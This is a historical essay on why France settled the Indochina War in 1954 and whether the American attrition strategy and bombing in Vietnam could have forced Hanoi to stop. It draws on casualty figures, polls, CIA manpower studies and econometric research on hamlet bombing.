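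It is also unclear whether a strike would have worked. Fall thought a massive air operation might have broken the siege, or at least delayed the surrender until after the Geneva talks opened. Shull thought the Viet Minh were too strong and determined for that. Heavy bombers would have carried far more explosives than the French planes, but they would have faced the same cloud and well-hidden guns. By April the attackers' trenches were so close to the French lines that large raids would have endangered the garrison.

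### The cost of the battle

Estimates of the number of French Union soldiers killed in action range from about 1,100 to 2,300. Another 429 died of wounds, 1,606 were missing, and the Viet Minh took about 11,700 prisoners, about 40 percent of them wounded. These figures add up to between 14,900 and 16,000, which roughly matches the 15,000 to 16,000 men who fought there.

The Viet Minh lost more men in the fighting than the French. The official Vietnamese count is 13,930 military casualties, including 4,020 dead or missing. French intelligence estimated about 20,000, which Goscha considers closer to the truth. He puts losses for the whole campaign, from November 1953 to July 1954, at 25,000, including porters and other civilians. He also thinks the campaign pushed the population under Viet Minh rule close to its limit.

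France could have replaced the garrison more easily than the Viet Minh could have repeated the effort. The camp had held only about 3 percent of the French and allied troops in Indochina, and the French side still controlled Hanoi, Saigon and the other main cities. In mid-March Maurice Dejean, France's commissioner-general in Indochina, had told an American diplomat that he was fairly confident of winning. He thought a defeat would mean losing only 12 battalions but would have disastrous political effects in Vietnam and France, according to the diplomat's telegram, published by the Office of the Historian.

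## Why France settled in 1954

The French side lost only about 3 percent of its troops in Indochina at Dien Bien Phu. Eleven weeks later, France agreed to hand over the northern half of Vietnam, including Hanoi, which the Viet Minh had not captured. France settled partly because of the condition of its army and partly because politicians in Paris had been looking for a way out since before the battle.

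### What France still held

The percentage understates the loss, because the garrison included 17 of the army's best battalions. According to Cadeau's *La guerre d'Indochine*, General René Cogny still had 70 battalions in the Red River Delta, but 42 were guarding posts and roads, which left only 28 to meet an attack. The Viet Minh had 40 good battalions in the delta, and French intelligence expected the divisions from Dien Bien Phu to be ready to join them by 20 June.

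French generals disagreed about how dangerous this was. Navarre thought he could face an attack "with confidence", because French guns, aircraft and mobile units could do far more in the delta than in the mountains. He worried mainly about the morale of the Vietnamese population and troops. In May, Paris sent General Paul Ely with Salan to report. Ely feared a second disaster and wanted to give up exposed areas. In June the government replaced Navarre with Ely, whose first duty was to save the Expeditionary Corps.

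Ely's withdrawals had mixed results. On 24 June a mobile group of about 3,200 men left An Khe, in the central highlands, and was ambushed that afternoon. It lost 90 percent of its vehicles and about 1,000 men killed, wounded or missing. Cadeau thinks An Khe could have held out until the peace talks ended. The evacuation of the southern delta went much better. In a week the French brought out 68,000 people and lost 65 dead, while the Viet Minh lost more than 500. With reinforcements and fewer posts to guard, the French had 51 battalions available by the end of June, about as many as the Viet Minh. They repelled further attacks around the delta in July.

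The Vietnamese troops on the French side were in much worse condition. The armies of the Associated States, as the French called the non-communist governments of Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, recorded 2,187 desertions in 1953 and 32,336 in the first half of 1954, according to UQAM's *Desertion, French Union Forces*. Large parts of the southern delta had depended on these soldiers. One French officer wrote that his side lost about a battalion and three posts there every week in May and June. France could probably have held Hanoi and the port of Haiphong for some time, but could not have recovered the countryside without many more troops from home.

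### How Paris kept the war away from voters

No French government would send conscripts to Indochina, so the army recruited in the colonies and, increasingly, in Vietnam itself. Officers called this *jaunissement*, or "yellowing". *Le jaunissement de la Légion en Indochine, 1950-1954* explains that even the Foreign Legion began to take in Indochinese soldiers in 1950, to find men quickly and cheaply. General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny, who took command late that year, sped up the growth of the Vietnamese army, and in 1951 he and the Vietnamese government introduced conscription in Vietnam as part of a mass mobilisation.

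The deaths show who did the fighting. UQAM gives both the official count and Bodin's.

| Origin of the dead | Official count, 1955 | Bodin's count |
|---|---|---|
| France | 20,700 (22%) | 18,015 (16%) |
| North and sub-Saharan Africa | 15,200 (16%) | 13,073 (12%) |
| Foreign Legion | 11,600 (13%) | 9,235 (8%) |
| Indochinese regulars in the French army | 27,700 (30%) | 29,228 (26%) |
| Indochinese auxiliaries and Associated States' armies | 17,600 (19%) | 42,481 (38%) |
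| **Total** | **92,800** | **112,032** |

On the official count, the war killed about 2,300 French nationals a year, in a country of more than 40 million people.

France had less success in passing on the cost of the war. It paid about 70 percent of the total, according to UQAM's *Financial Cost of Indochina War, France*, which follows the historian Hugues Tertrais. American money came late, covering about 40 percent of the cost in 1952 and almost 80 percent by 1954. Grosser's *France's Indochina War* gives almost 75 percent for early 1954. These figures are hard to reconcile with UQAM's *Economy of War, France*, which gives an American average of only 41.9 percent for 1952 to 1954. The figure of almost 80 percent may be what Washington had agreed to pay for 1954, since France had asked it to raise its share to 80 percent and the aid stopped that July.

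Grosser finds that the war was becoming cheaper for France just as more of its politicians called for ending it. American aid also supplied dollars that France needed for its currency reserves. If money had been the only consideration, France should have been keener to leave in 1951 than in 1954.

### Why support fell anyway

The French polling institute Ifop asked people five times what France should do in Indochina. Respondents answered in their own words, so the categories changed from poll to poll, but the answers fall into a few broad groups. The figures come from Ifop's *1945-1954 : La Guerre d'Indochine* (2014).

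| Answer | July 1947 | July 1949 | Oct. 1950 | May 1953 | Feb. 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore order or send reinforcements | 37% | 19% | 27% | 15% | 7% |
| Negotiate, stop the war or leave | 37% | 49% | 42% | 50% | 60% |
| Other | 5% | 7% | 11% | 12% | 4% |
| No opinion | 21% | 25% | 20% | 23% | 29% |

The last poll came a month before the siege of Dien Bien Phu began, so a majority already wanted to end the war before the defeat. Opinion had responded to earlier fighting, though. In April 1951, after de Lattre had beaten Giap's attacks on the delta, Ifop asked a slightly different question and found 32 percent for reinforcements and 26 percent for withdrawal. By May 1953, even among voters for Charles de Gaulle's party, who were the most warlike, only 36 percent supported restoring order by force.

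Few French people cared much about the war. In February 1954 only 23 percent followed the news from Indochina regularly, down from 30 percent nine months earlier, and 32 percent never followed it. In 1951, one in three people polled named the cost of meat among their greatest concerns, according to UQAM's *Public Opinion, French*. Alain Ruscio's *L'opinion française et la guerre d'Indochine (1945-1954)* (1991) finds that neither supporters nor opponents of the war ever won massive approval. The polls are good evidence that a government could leave without much risk from the voters, but they give little reason to think that voters forced it to.

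Organised opposition to the war came mainly from the left. The French Communist Party had at first wanted to keep the empire, partly to protect it from the United States. It later campaigned against what it called the "dirty war" and demanded direct talks with Ho Chi Minh. Pierre Mendès France, of the centre-left Radical Party, had called for negotiations since 1950. By 1953 the idea of a settlement with the communist powers also attracted some Gaullists and Christian Democrats, partly because it might help them escape the European Defence Community, a planned joint army in which West Germans would serve.

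France also needed soldiers in Europe. In 1950 the government told parliament that Western defence plans required France to be able to field 10 divisions in 1951 and 20 in 1953, according to Sénat (1950). It wanted conscripts to serve for eighteen months, and the minister complained that the army was already short of sergeants and other non-commissioned officers. The war in Indochina was fought by volunteers, so it drew on the same professional officers and sergeants that the new divisions needed to train and lead conscripts. Each one who died there was therefore also a loss to the army in Europe, even if most voters never noticed. When de Lattre asked for reinforcements in 1951, the government balked because it gave priority to Europe and North Africa.

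UQAM reports that France had to triple its military budget between 1948 and 1952, and its rearmament in Europe cost more than the war in Indochina. Private French assets in Indochina also fell by two thirds between 1943 and 1954, as businesses moved their money elsewhere, mostly to Africa.

France's purpose in the war also became less clear. In 1946 France was fighting to recover a colony. From 1949 it claimed to be defending a Vietnamese state under the former emperor Bao Dai, inside the French Union, the new name for the empire. In Ifop's October 1950 poll, only 9 percent of respondents considered the war a purely French affair, while 44 percent saw it as part of the struggle between capitalism and communism. This view of the war made it easier to justify to the Americans, but also gave French voters a reason to ask why France should do the fighting.

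A financial scandal then damaged the alliance with Bao Dai's government. The official exchange rate overvalued the piastre, Indochina's currency, and well-connected people made large profits by changing it into francs. *Le Monde* exposed the trade in November 1952, according to UQAM's *Currency, French Indochina*. In May 1953 Paris devalued the piastre without consulting the Associated States, and they demanded fuller independence in response. Joseph Laniel's government promised that summer to "perfect" their independence. Many French officers had already concluded that France would soon have to leave whether it won or lost.

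French leaders still had reasons to stay. Grosser stresses that they feared the United States would lose interest in defending Europe if France looked weak in Asia, and they hoped that fighting on would restore their country's standing as a great power. But these aims required them to keep American goodwill, not necessarily to defeat the Viet Minh. The need for that goodwill also made them slow to negotiate, because Washington was paying for the war and opposed a deal.

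### Mendès France's deadline

At Geneva, Georges Bidault, Laniel's foreign minister, said he was starting the talks on Indochina with "a two of clubs and a three of diamonds". He wanted to show that France would fight on if it could not get acceptable terms, and hoped the United States would threaten to intervene. Washington urged France to be firm but would not commit to fighting.

Laniel's government fell on 12 June. Mendès France became prime minister on the night of 17 to 18 June and promised to resign if he had no agreement by 20 July. He also threatened to send conscripts to Indochina if the talks failed. In February, only 7 percent of the public had supported sending reinforcements, so he probably could not have kept the war going for long this way. But the Viet Minh could not be sure of that, and if he resigned, they might face a successor less willing to compromise.

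Military officers did much of the bargaining. At first both sides tried to draw ceasefire zones around the places their troops held, which produced a patchwork map. General Henri Delteil, one of the French negotiators, later admitted that he had claimed most of Indochina for France while his opponent claimed almost everything outside the large towns, and that neither was being honest. From 10 June French and Viet Minh officers met secretly in a villa outside Geneva, without telling Bao Dai's delegation. By 20 June both sides had accepted partition, which the delegation fiercely opposed.

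Negotiators settled the last terms in the early hours of 21 July, after officials had stopped the clocks so that Mendès France could meet his deadline. The French would leave the territory north of the 17th parallel within 300 days and the Viet Minh would move their troops out of the south. Elections across Vietnam were to follow in July 1956. Laos and Cambodia kept their royal governments. In Ifop's next poll, 58 percent of respondents thought these were the best ceasefire terms France could have hoped for in the circumstances, and 11 percent called them a surrender.

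### Why the Viet Minh accepted less than they held

The Viet Minh gave up territory far south of the new border, including the stretch of central coast that Navarre had attacked in Operation Atlante. They had asked for a line at the 13th parallel, while the French wanted one at the Porte d'Annam, a pass a little north of the 17th. The agreed line was much closer to the French proposal.

Cadeau gives most of the credit for the compromises to Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier and foreign minister. The Viet Minh delegation wanted the conference to recognise communist movements in Laos and Cambodia as governments. Zhou knew these movements were weak. They had about 5,000 fighters between them, while the Viet Minh had 28,000 soldiers in the two countries. He pressed the Viet Minh to drop the demand, which they formally did on 16 June. He also proposed gathering the two armies into large separate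 zones, which led to partition, and the Chinese persuaded their allies to give the French more time to leave the north. This was communist China's first major international conference. The talks on Korea had failed, and Zhou did not want those on Indochina to fail too.

Soviet pressure seems to have been lighter, though the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, helped settle the final terms, including the two-year wait for elections. Grosser writes that Moscow and Beijing were reluctant to see a more aggressive United States take France's place. In early July, Zhou met Ho and Giap at Liuzhou, in southern China, and warned them that asking for too much could bring the Americans in. This was plausible because Washington had debated air strikes three months earlier.

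The Viet Minh had their own reasons to stop. Their army and the people who supplied it were worn out after Dien Bien Phu, and Giap estimated that the French side still had far more soldiers. Cadeau finds it surprising that Giap did not attack the delta immediately, before the French could reorganise. Giap may have been unable to, since his best divisions were resting and absorbing recruits, or he may have been waiting for the outcome of the Geneva conference. The Viet Minh leaders expected to win the elections, so a two-year pause seemed reasonable if it avoided war with the United States.

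### Whether the army or the politicians gave way

The order of events supports the view that France settled because it had lost the political will to fight. The French government already wanted a way out when it appointed Navarre, ten months before the siege. The French writer Raymond Aron thought the defeat helped governments that had been too weak to decide to leave "without an excuse". If Navarre had won, France would probably still have negotiated, but it might not have conceded the whole of the north.

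But the army's failures were a large part of why Paris wanted to leave. The army had tried for more than seven years to destroy the Viet Minh, who had only grown stronger. By the summer of 1954 it could defend the main towns but had no prospect of winning with the troops Paris would send. France had more men, as Mendès France's threat to send conscripts showed, but its leaders had decided years earlier that Indochina was not worth conscription. After Dien Bien Phu, they had little hope of succeeding without it.

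French governments kept the war going for years with volunteers, Vietnamese soldiers and, later, American money. They still tired of it because officials and generals had to choose between Indochina, Europe and Africa, much as Mack would expect. They also could not quickly recruit more volunteers, and Vietnamese soldiers deserted in large numbers once France seemed likely to leave. Most French voters had sacrificed little for the war, but they had also been given little reason to defend it.

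In November 1954, less than four months after the Geneva Accords, a revolt broke out in Algeria. About a million Europeans lived there, compared with some 40,000 in Indochina before the war. France sent conscripts to fight in Algeria, which it had not done in Indochina.

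## Whether attrition could have made Hanoi stop

Unlike France, the United States sent conscripts to Vietnam, but it could not use them to force Hanoi to surrender because Johnson had ruled out invading the North. American leaders hoped instead that Hanoi would call off the war in the South once it had lost enough men. Historians call that level of loss the breaking point.

### How killing soldiers was supposed to end the war

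In February 1966 McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, met Westmoreland in Honolulu and gave him goals for the year. According to Daddis's *No Sure Victory* (2009), one goal was to wear down communist forces as fast as they could field new men. Officers used the term "crossover point" for the moment when losses overtook replacements. Other goals concerned pacification, but Westmoreland thought he had to break up the enemy's large units first. He did not expect the enemy to replace them easily, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The In-Country War* quotes him describing an enemy with "relatively limited manpower".

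His main method was search and destroy, which meant sending troops to find communist units and kill as many of their men as possible. In September 1966 a newly arrived American brigade began looking for camps and supplies northwest of Saigon, in what became Operation Attleboro. On 3 November the brigade ran into the Viet Cong's 9th Division in dense jungle and took casualties from mines, booby traps and snipers. The command rushed in brigades from two other divisions. By late November, 18 American and three South Vietnamese infantry battalions had taken part, and American aircraft had dropped 12,000 tons of ordnance. Daddis thinks the Americans were so preoccupied with finding enemy units that they overlooked the Viet Cong's political organisation in the villages.

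In April 1967 Westmoreland told Johnson that communist losses had passed the crossover point in most of South Vietnam. His staff's estimates of enemy strength were too poor to show whether this was true. According to *The War in Numbers*, their figure for guerrillas and militia stayed at exactly 112,760 from May 1966 to October 1967 because it was based on almost no research. In August 1967 the command's intelligence chief told his officers that the figure for combat strength, particularly guerrillas, "must take a steady and significant downward trend". In October the command left the militia and political workers out of the total, which fell from 295,840 to 235,852.

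Reaching it would not necessarily have ended the war either, because Hanoi could have gone on fighting with a shrinking army. Hanoi could also have become discouraged and given up earlier.

### Why officials thought Hanoi would give up

Mueller argues that officials were wrong but had good historical reasons for hope. They were asking Hanoi only to leave the South alone, and communists elsewhere had settled for less than they wanted. Walt Rostow, a senior State Department official, suggested in 1965 that the insurgents might become discouraged and give up, as others had in Greece, Malaya and the Philippines. In Korea, the communists had negotiated a return to roughly the prewar border. Officials also hoped that Moscow would tire of the war and press Hanoi to settle. Greece was a precedent for this too, since the civil war there had collapsed after Yugoslavia stopped giving the communists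 aid and sanctuary.

At the end of 1965 McNamara put the chance of success by early 1967 at fifty-fifty. In a meeting on 18 December, Johnson asked him whether this meant there was "no sure victory" whatever the military did. McNamara agreed and said, "We have been too optimistic."

The precedents also resembled Vietnam only loosely. Malaya's insurgents came mostly from the Chinese minority and had no friendly country on their border. In Korea, communist battle deaths were less than 0.2 percent of the combined population of China and North Korea, but most of that population was Chinese. North Korea alone may have lost 6 percent of its population, and only China's intervention saved it from defeat. The Korean War therefore showed that China would accept a draw after losing a tiny share of its people, but it was weak evidence of what a small country trying to unify itself would accept.

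### How many soldiers the communists lost

The Pentagon put communist battle deaths from 1965 to 1974 at 950,765. This figure came partly from the body count, the number of enemy dead that American and South Vietnamese units reported after each fight. Commanders who reported low counts risked losing promotions, so many officers counted dead civilians as soldiers or made up a number. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded a battalion in Vietnam and later led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, admitted that he and other officers had lied about body counts. In the 1974 survey of American generals, 61 percent said the body count was "often inflated" and 26 percent called it reasonably accurate.

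Westmoreland's headquarters defended the count with a study of 70 captured documents, which seemed to confirm the total for 1966. Alain Enthoven, who had run the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, and his colleague K. Wayne Smith later wrote that the same documents suggested the count was at least 30 percent too high. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer 1975), a collection of the office's papers, gives one reason for the difference. Headquarters treated every document as covering a single month, although some covered several. One unit of 596 men had lost 67 over six months, a little under 2 percent a month, but headquarters counted this as 11 percent a month.

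Mueller accepts that the official total is much too high and estimates 500,000 to 600,000 battle deaths, about 40 percent below the Pentagon's figure and about twice the American and South Vietnamese battle deaths combined. His estimate is consistent with a 1969 interview in which Giap replied "That's quite exact" when the Italian journalist Oriana Fallaci said the Americans claimed he had lost half a million men.

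To compare these losses with those in other wars, Mueller calculated them as a share of the population. He took North Vietnam's 1960 population of 15.9 million and added about 4 million of South Vietnam's 14 million, a rough allowance for those loyal to the communists, for a total of about 20 million. By this estimate, the communists had lost 2.5 to 3 percent of their population in battle. He compared this with a study by David Singer and Melvin Small of 100 international wars since 1816, in which hardly any of the hundreds of participants had lost as much as 2 percent.

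| Side | Battle deaths as a share of prewar population |
|---|---|
| Paraguay, Chaco War, 1932–35 | 5.6% |
| Germany and the Soviet Union, Second World War | 4.4% each |
| France, First World War | 3.3% |
| **Vietnamese communists, 1965–74** | **2.5–3%** |
| Germany, First World War | 2.7% |
| Japan, Second World War | 1.4% |
| United States, Second World War | 0.3% |
| **United States, Vietnam** | **About 0.02%** |

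The last figure is 46,498 American battle deaths divided by a population of about 200 million. Relative to population, the communists lost more than a hundred times as many soldiers as the Americans did.

Moïse doubts that the American total should be discounted much. He thinks fewer than half of the communist soldiers who died did so where the other side could count them. Bombs and shells killed many out of sight, others died of disease, and comrades often carried bodies away. He thinks these uncounted deaths at least roughly offset the invented ones. The American claim of 851,000 for 1965 to 1972 could therefore be about right, and Hanoi's later figure of 1.1 million dead does not obviously conflict with it. If Hanoi's figure is correct, the communists lost 5.5 percent of Mueller's 20 million, though the figure probably includes deaths from disease. Malaria and other illnesses reportedly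 killed 10 to 20 percent of the men on the march south.

Higher totals strengthen Mueller's finding, but his population base is partly a guess. If the base is the population of both Vietnams, the communist share falls to between 1.7 and 2 percent, still above Japan's. His list also leaves out civil wars, in which people may accept heavier losses because neither side has another country to go home to.

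Judging by his own numbers, this seems to matter. If 4 million southerners supported the communists, about 10 million did not. South Vietnam had lost 220,357 soldiers in battle by 1974, or 2.2 percent of those 10 million. That is also well above Japan's share, and Saigon's army was still fighting. The communists' willingness to go on after such losses was therefore less unusual within Vietnam than it looks when compared with other countries' wars.

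### Whether Hanoi could replace its dead

The communists also lost these men over ten years, while Germany lost a similar share in little more than four years in the First World War. Mueller estimates that an average of about 55,000 communist soldiers died in battle each year. About 200,000 young men in North Vietnam turned 17 each year, and at least 120,000 of them were fit for military service.

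Armies lose men to wounds, capture and desertion as well as death. In March 1968 American intelligence agencies estimated whether Hanoi could replace all these losses, and CIA's *The Attrition of Vietnamese Communist Forces, 1968-1969* (1968) gives the calculation. The analysts chose a "worst case" for Hanoi, in which the communists lost 800 people a day in the South from all causes, or about 300,000 a year. They assumed that the Viet Cong would recruit 85,000 southerners a year and that Hanoi would draft 100,000 of the northerners who came of age. To replace the rest, Hanoi could send 50,000 spare troops and draw on 500,000 workers the economy could do without.

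The first column below follows the CIA's assumptions. The other two apply its method to the average year from 1965 to 1972, using the American claim of 851,000 communist dead, or about 106,000 a year. Multiplying by 1.62, the study's allowance for prisoners, deserters and men disabled by wounds, gives total losses of about 172,000 a year.

| Men per year | Worst case, 1968–69 | Average year, 1965–72 | Average year, no southern recruits |
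|---|---|---|---|
| Losses in the South | 300,000 | 172,000 | 172,000 |
| Losses in the North and Laos | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Southern recruits | 85,000 | 85,000 | 0 |
| New northern conscripts | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| **Shortfall** | **165,000** | **37,000** | **122,000** |
| **Years until the 550,000 spare men run out** | **3.3** | **15** | **4.5** |

Even in the worst case, Hanoi could have gone on until 1971, and the analysts concluded that manpower did not limit how long it could fight. Viet Cong recruiting suffered badly after Tet, which is why the third column matters, but even with no Viet Cong recruits at all, the North's spare men would have lasted more than four years. Running out of spare men would not have ended the war either, since Hanoi could have started drafting workers its economy needed. In 1968 North Vietnam had more than a million fit men it had not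 yet drafted.

In his covering memorandum to the defence secretary, included in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The Attrition Study*, General Wheeler accepted that, by the study's figures, attrition alone could not win the war within two years. But he did not believe North Vietnam could keep fighting until it ran out of able-bodied men, and he expected the quality of its army to fall. Hanoi had already cut training for officers and sergeants from two years to eight months. At 300,000 losses a year, it would have to replace nearly all its full-time fighters in the South every year.

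Wheeler thought Hanoi might run short of men if the United States bombed targets in populated areas more freely or sent ground troops into the North, or if Viet Cong recruiting fell sharply. He may have been right about an invasion, but Hanoi would then have been fighting for its survival rather than in a war it could abandon. Mueller thinks the Americans might then have faced a guerrilla war across all of Indochina.

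### Who chose when to fight

The sum also treats the communists' losses as fixed, but the communists had a great deal of control over how many men they lost. A 1967 paper in Thayer's collection classified 56 firefights from 1966. In 79 percent of them, the timing of the fight or the communists' position or strength surprised the Americans. The communists often ambushed a moving unit or attacked a camp, but in some cases the Americans walked into hidden bunkers. An army study of other battles found that the communists started 88 percent of them.

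The 56 fights were ones that two writers had described in detail, so they may not be typical. After-action reports give a less one-sided result. Analysts could classify only about a third of the communist losses, and 62 percent of those came in fights the communists had sought.

A September 1968 paper instead examined what made deaths rise and fall. Communist attacks could account for about 85 percent of the variation in both communist and American combat deaths. This alone proves little, since more people naturally die when there are more attacks. The stronger evidence is that deaths on either side hardly changed when the Americans and their allies mounted more operations. In July 1968, communist deaths fell sharply even though allied operations were at a very high level.

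Westmoreland's troops could therefore kill many communists when the communists chose to fight, but could not make them keep fighting at that rate. If losses approached the crossover point, Hanoi could pull its forces back until it had replaced the troops it had lost. The analysts estimated that Hanoi could sustain even the losses of early 1968 for at least three more years.

Wheeler pointed out that if the large communist units pulled back from the populated areas, Saigon would gain time to strengthen its army and the Viet Cong would find it harder to recruit. Much of this happened after 1968, when the government gained control of most villages. Attrition helped push the communists back, and it may have delayed their victory by years. But Hanoi reached only what Betts called a bending point, and did not give up its aim.

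### Whether Hanoi was close to giving up

Several commanders believed the United States had stopped just short of victory. Westmoreland told the Senate in 1969 that the war would have been over, or nearly over, if the bombing had continued. Sir Robert Thompson, a British counterinsurgency expert who had served in Malaya, and Admiral Ulysses Sharp, the former commander of American forces in the Pacific, thought the bombing of December 1972 had broken Hanoi's will.

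Mueller cites an estimate of 30,000 communist dead in the Tet Offensive alone, yet the communists kept fighting hard. An average of 403 Americans died each week during the 21 weeks of very heavy combat from 29 January to 22 June 1968. The communists lost another 50,000 to 100,000 dead in their 1972 offensive and attacked again less than three years later.

The evidence for a collapse of will in 1972 is thin. Thompson pointed out that the North had used up its anti-aircraft missiles around Hanoi and that American mines made it hard to import food. Sharp quoted an American prisoner who had seen his guards cower with "ashen" faces during the raids. Shortages can force a government to pause, but neither they nor the guards' fear shows that Hanoi's leaders were ready to give up the South.

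Mueller admits that nobody knows where the breaking point was. He suggests it might have been only a little higher, at 4 or 5 percent of the population, or might have been close to extermination. But if Hanoi's figure of 1.1 million dead is right, the communists had already passed 5 percent without stopping.

The best direct evidence about morale comes from Konrad Kellen, who conducted several studies for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the American military. The studies included long interviews with North Vietnamese and Viet Cong prisoners. According to Mueller, Kellen found their morale higher than that of German soldiers in the Second World War or Chinese soldiers in Korea. They believed in their cause, hated the Americans and were convinced they could not lose, even though their officers told them the war would be long. Kellen did not think they were fanatics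 or especially devoted to communist ideology. The party used regular self-criticism sessions to try to rid them of the fear of death.

Kellen published this assessment in 1972, before anyone knew who would win, so it does not infer Hanoi's determination from its victory. Prisoners may have repeated what their officers had taught them, but they were also free to complain about those officers to an enemy who wanted to hear it. Kellen noted that very few North Vietnamese defected and that no unit ever surrendered. Morale was weaker among the southern guerrillas. Thayer reports that about 245 communist fighters defected each week in 1966, though his office estimated that only about a fifth came from combat units.

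Kellen's interviews reveal more about the soldiers than about the leaders who could have ended the war. The minutes of the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, would be much better evidence about those leaders, especially the minutes from 1969 and late 1972. If the leaders argued only about when to attack next, Mueller and Betts are right that the losses never brought them close to giving up the South. If some of them wanted to accept a separate South Vietnam, Westmoreland's strategy came closer to working than it now appears. Conscription records and dated lists of the dead could also show whether losses ever exceeded replacements, and for how long.

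## What American bombing achieved

American commanders relied on aircraft and artillery for much of the killing that attrition required, and they often used both near people's homes. In South Vietnam they hoped to destroy the Viet Cong or frighten villagers out of helping them, but bombing and shelling villages seems to have helped the Viet Cong. In the North they hoped to cut off supplies and convince Hanoi to give up. That bombing failed under Johnson, but American aircraft helped stop Hanoi's invasion of the South in 1972.

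### Bombs and shells in the villages

Officials had several theories about why bombing villages would work. Westmoreland compared the guerrillas to fish and the peasants who supported them to water, which he thought the Americans might have to dry up. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that moving peasants into the cities on a massive scale would deprive a rural revolution of its base. Rostow wanted a "ruthless" show of power to convince the peasants that Saigon was going to win.

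It is hard to tell whether any of this worked, because pilots usually bombed places where the Viet Cong were already strong. If those places stayed communist, the bombing was not necessarily the reason. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, the economists Dell and Querubin (2017) used a rounding rule in an American computer to get around this problem.

From July 1969, American advisers rated hamlets with a new questionnaire of 169 questions. A computer grouped most of the answers into 19 topics, scored each topic from 1 to 5, and rounded each score to a whole number. It then combined the rounded scores into a single security grade from A to E. If there had been only two topics, a hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.50 would have rounded to two fives and received an A, while a nearly identical hamlet that scored 4.7 and 4.49 would have received a B. Air planners saw only the grade, and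 it was one of the factors they used to allocate each week's strikes. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to fresh intelligence, so the grade could affect where those strikes went.

The computer never printed the unrounded scores. Dell and Querubin recalculated them from the original answers and compared about 12,000 hamlets that fell just above or just below a threshold. In the quarter after the rating, bombs or shells landed near homes in 28 percent of months on average, and the rate was 5.4 percentage points higher in hamlets just below a threshold than in those just above. The two groups had received similar fire before the rating. Falling below a threshold made no difference in 1969, when the computer produced grades but planners did not yet receive them. Ground troops did not favour either group in the first quarter after a rating. The extra fire is therefore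 a likely cause of the differences that followed.

The table gives the estimated effect of going from no fire to the average amount, which was fire in 26 percent of the months before the Americans withdrew.

| Outcome | Average | Estimated effect of average fire |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political organisation active | 25% | +25 points |
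| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | +9 points |
| Government systematically collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in non-communist civic groups | 29% | −13 points |

The increase in guerrilla squads is especially important because their members came from the village itself, so fighters moving in from elsewhere can't explain it. The study also found little sign that people in neighbouring villages turned against the Viet Cong after seeing others bombed, or that the bombing drove peasants into the cities on the scale Huntington had in mind.

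The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. Over the whole period, falling below a threshold raised the share of months with fire by only 4.4 percentage points, so the estimates in the table are about six times as large as the differences between the two groups of hamlets. For guerrilla squads, that difference was between four and five points. The margin of error is also wide, so the true effect of average fire on the chance of having a squad could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 49 points.

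A second weakness is that the advisers who recorded the fire also recorded Viet Cong activity, and they might have exaggerated the activity to justify the fire. Other records make this less likely. American military files show more American attacks over the following years near the hamlets that received more fire, as one would expect if security there had worsened. In surveys run by Vietnamese interviewers, people in hamlets just below a threshold rated the police lower at keeping the Viet Cong out. The study's main measure does not separate bombs from shells, so its results apply to the two combined.

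The most likely explanation is that the fire killed and injured people who were not guerrillas. Half the bombs from an F-105, a common American fighter-bomber, landed more than 447 feet from the target. The Americans also held unarmed villagers responsible for things they could not control. One leaflet in Dell and Querubin's appendix told people that their village had been bombed because they gave food to the Viet Cong. Another advised them to ask the Viet Cong to leave. The fire also damaged the local economy, which may have made people more willing to join the guerrillas because they had less to lose. But the economic effects were weaker and slower to appear than the effects on security, so anger was probably the main cause.

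### Other evidence on firepower and insurgents

An earlier study, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* by Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, reached a similar conclusion by a weaker method. It combined pilots' reports with ratings of who controlled more than 10,000 hamlets in the second half of 1969, and counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike fell within two kilometres of its centre. Of the hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still fully under their control in December, compared with 51 percent of the others. The government was gaining ground across the country at the time, so these figures suggest that bombing mostly slowed its gains.

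But hamlets fully controlled by the Viet Cong were bombed about ten times as often as those fully controlled by the government, and the bombed hamlets may have been harder to win back for other reasons. Kocher and colleagues therefore used Viet Cong control in July and August to predict which hamlets would be bombed in September, then tested whether the predicted bombing was linked to control in December, holding September control constant. This works only if, with September control held constant, summer control affected December control only through the bombing. Dell and Querubin think this is unlikely. A hamlet where the Viet Cong were well established could be both more likely to be bombed in September and more likely to stay communist in December, and a single September rating would not capture how well established they were.

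The size of the estimates is another reason for doubt. With this method, each additional strike moved a hamlet about 1.4 steps towards the Viet Cong on a five-step scale, so three strikes would turn a fully government-controlled hamlet into a fully communist one. In a simpler calculation in the same article, ten strikes raised the chance of a fully communist hamlet staying that way by only 11.5 percentage points. The first method's estimate probably includes the effects of something besides bombing. The article also compares bombed hamlets with unbombed ones that were similar in population, terrain, wealth and earlier control, and again the government did worse in the bombed ones. That result is more believable, though the comparison can account only for recorded differences.

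Indiscriminate fire does not always help insurgents. The political scientist Jason Lyall found that Russian shelling of villages in Chechnya reduced later rebel attacks from them. Soldiers often fired at random, sometimes while drunk, so comparing shelled and unshelled villages is unusually reliable. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen rebels were organised locally, so their neighbours could put pressure on them, while the Viet Cong belonged to a national party with outside help. They also point out that attacks can fall because rebels already control a place and have nobody left to attack.

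In *Rage Against the Machines* (2009), Lyall and Isaiah Wilson, an army officer, studied 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005 and found that governments with more mechanised armies were more likely to lose. Soldiers who travel in vehicles and get their supplies from the rear have less contact with villagers, so they learn less about who the insurgents are. This fits Vietnam well, where American troops often did not know which villagers were guerrillas. But armies became mechanised during the same century in which colonial empires collapsed and nationalism spread, and these causes are difficult to separate. The study also looks at how armies were equipped and does not measure the effect of bombing.

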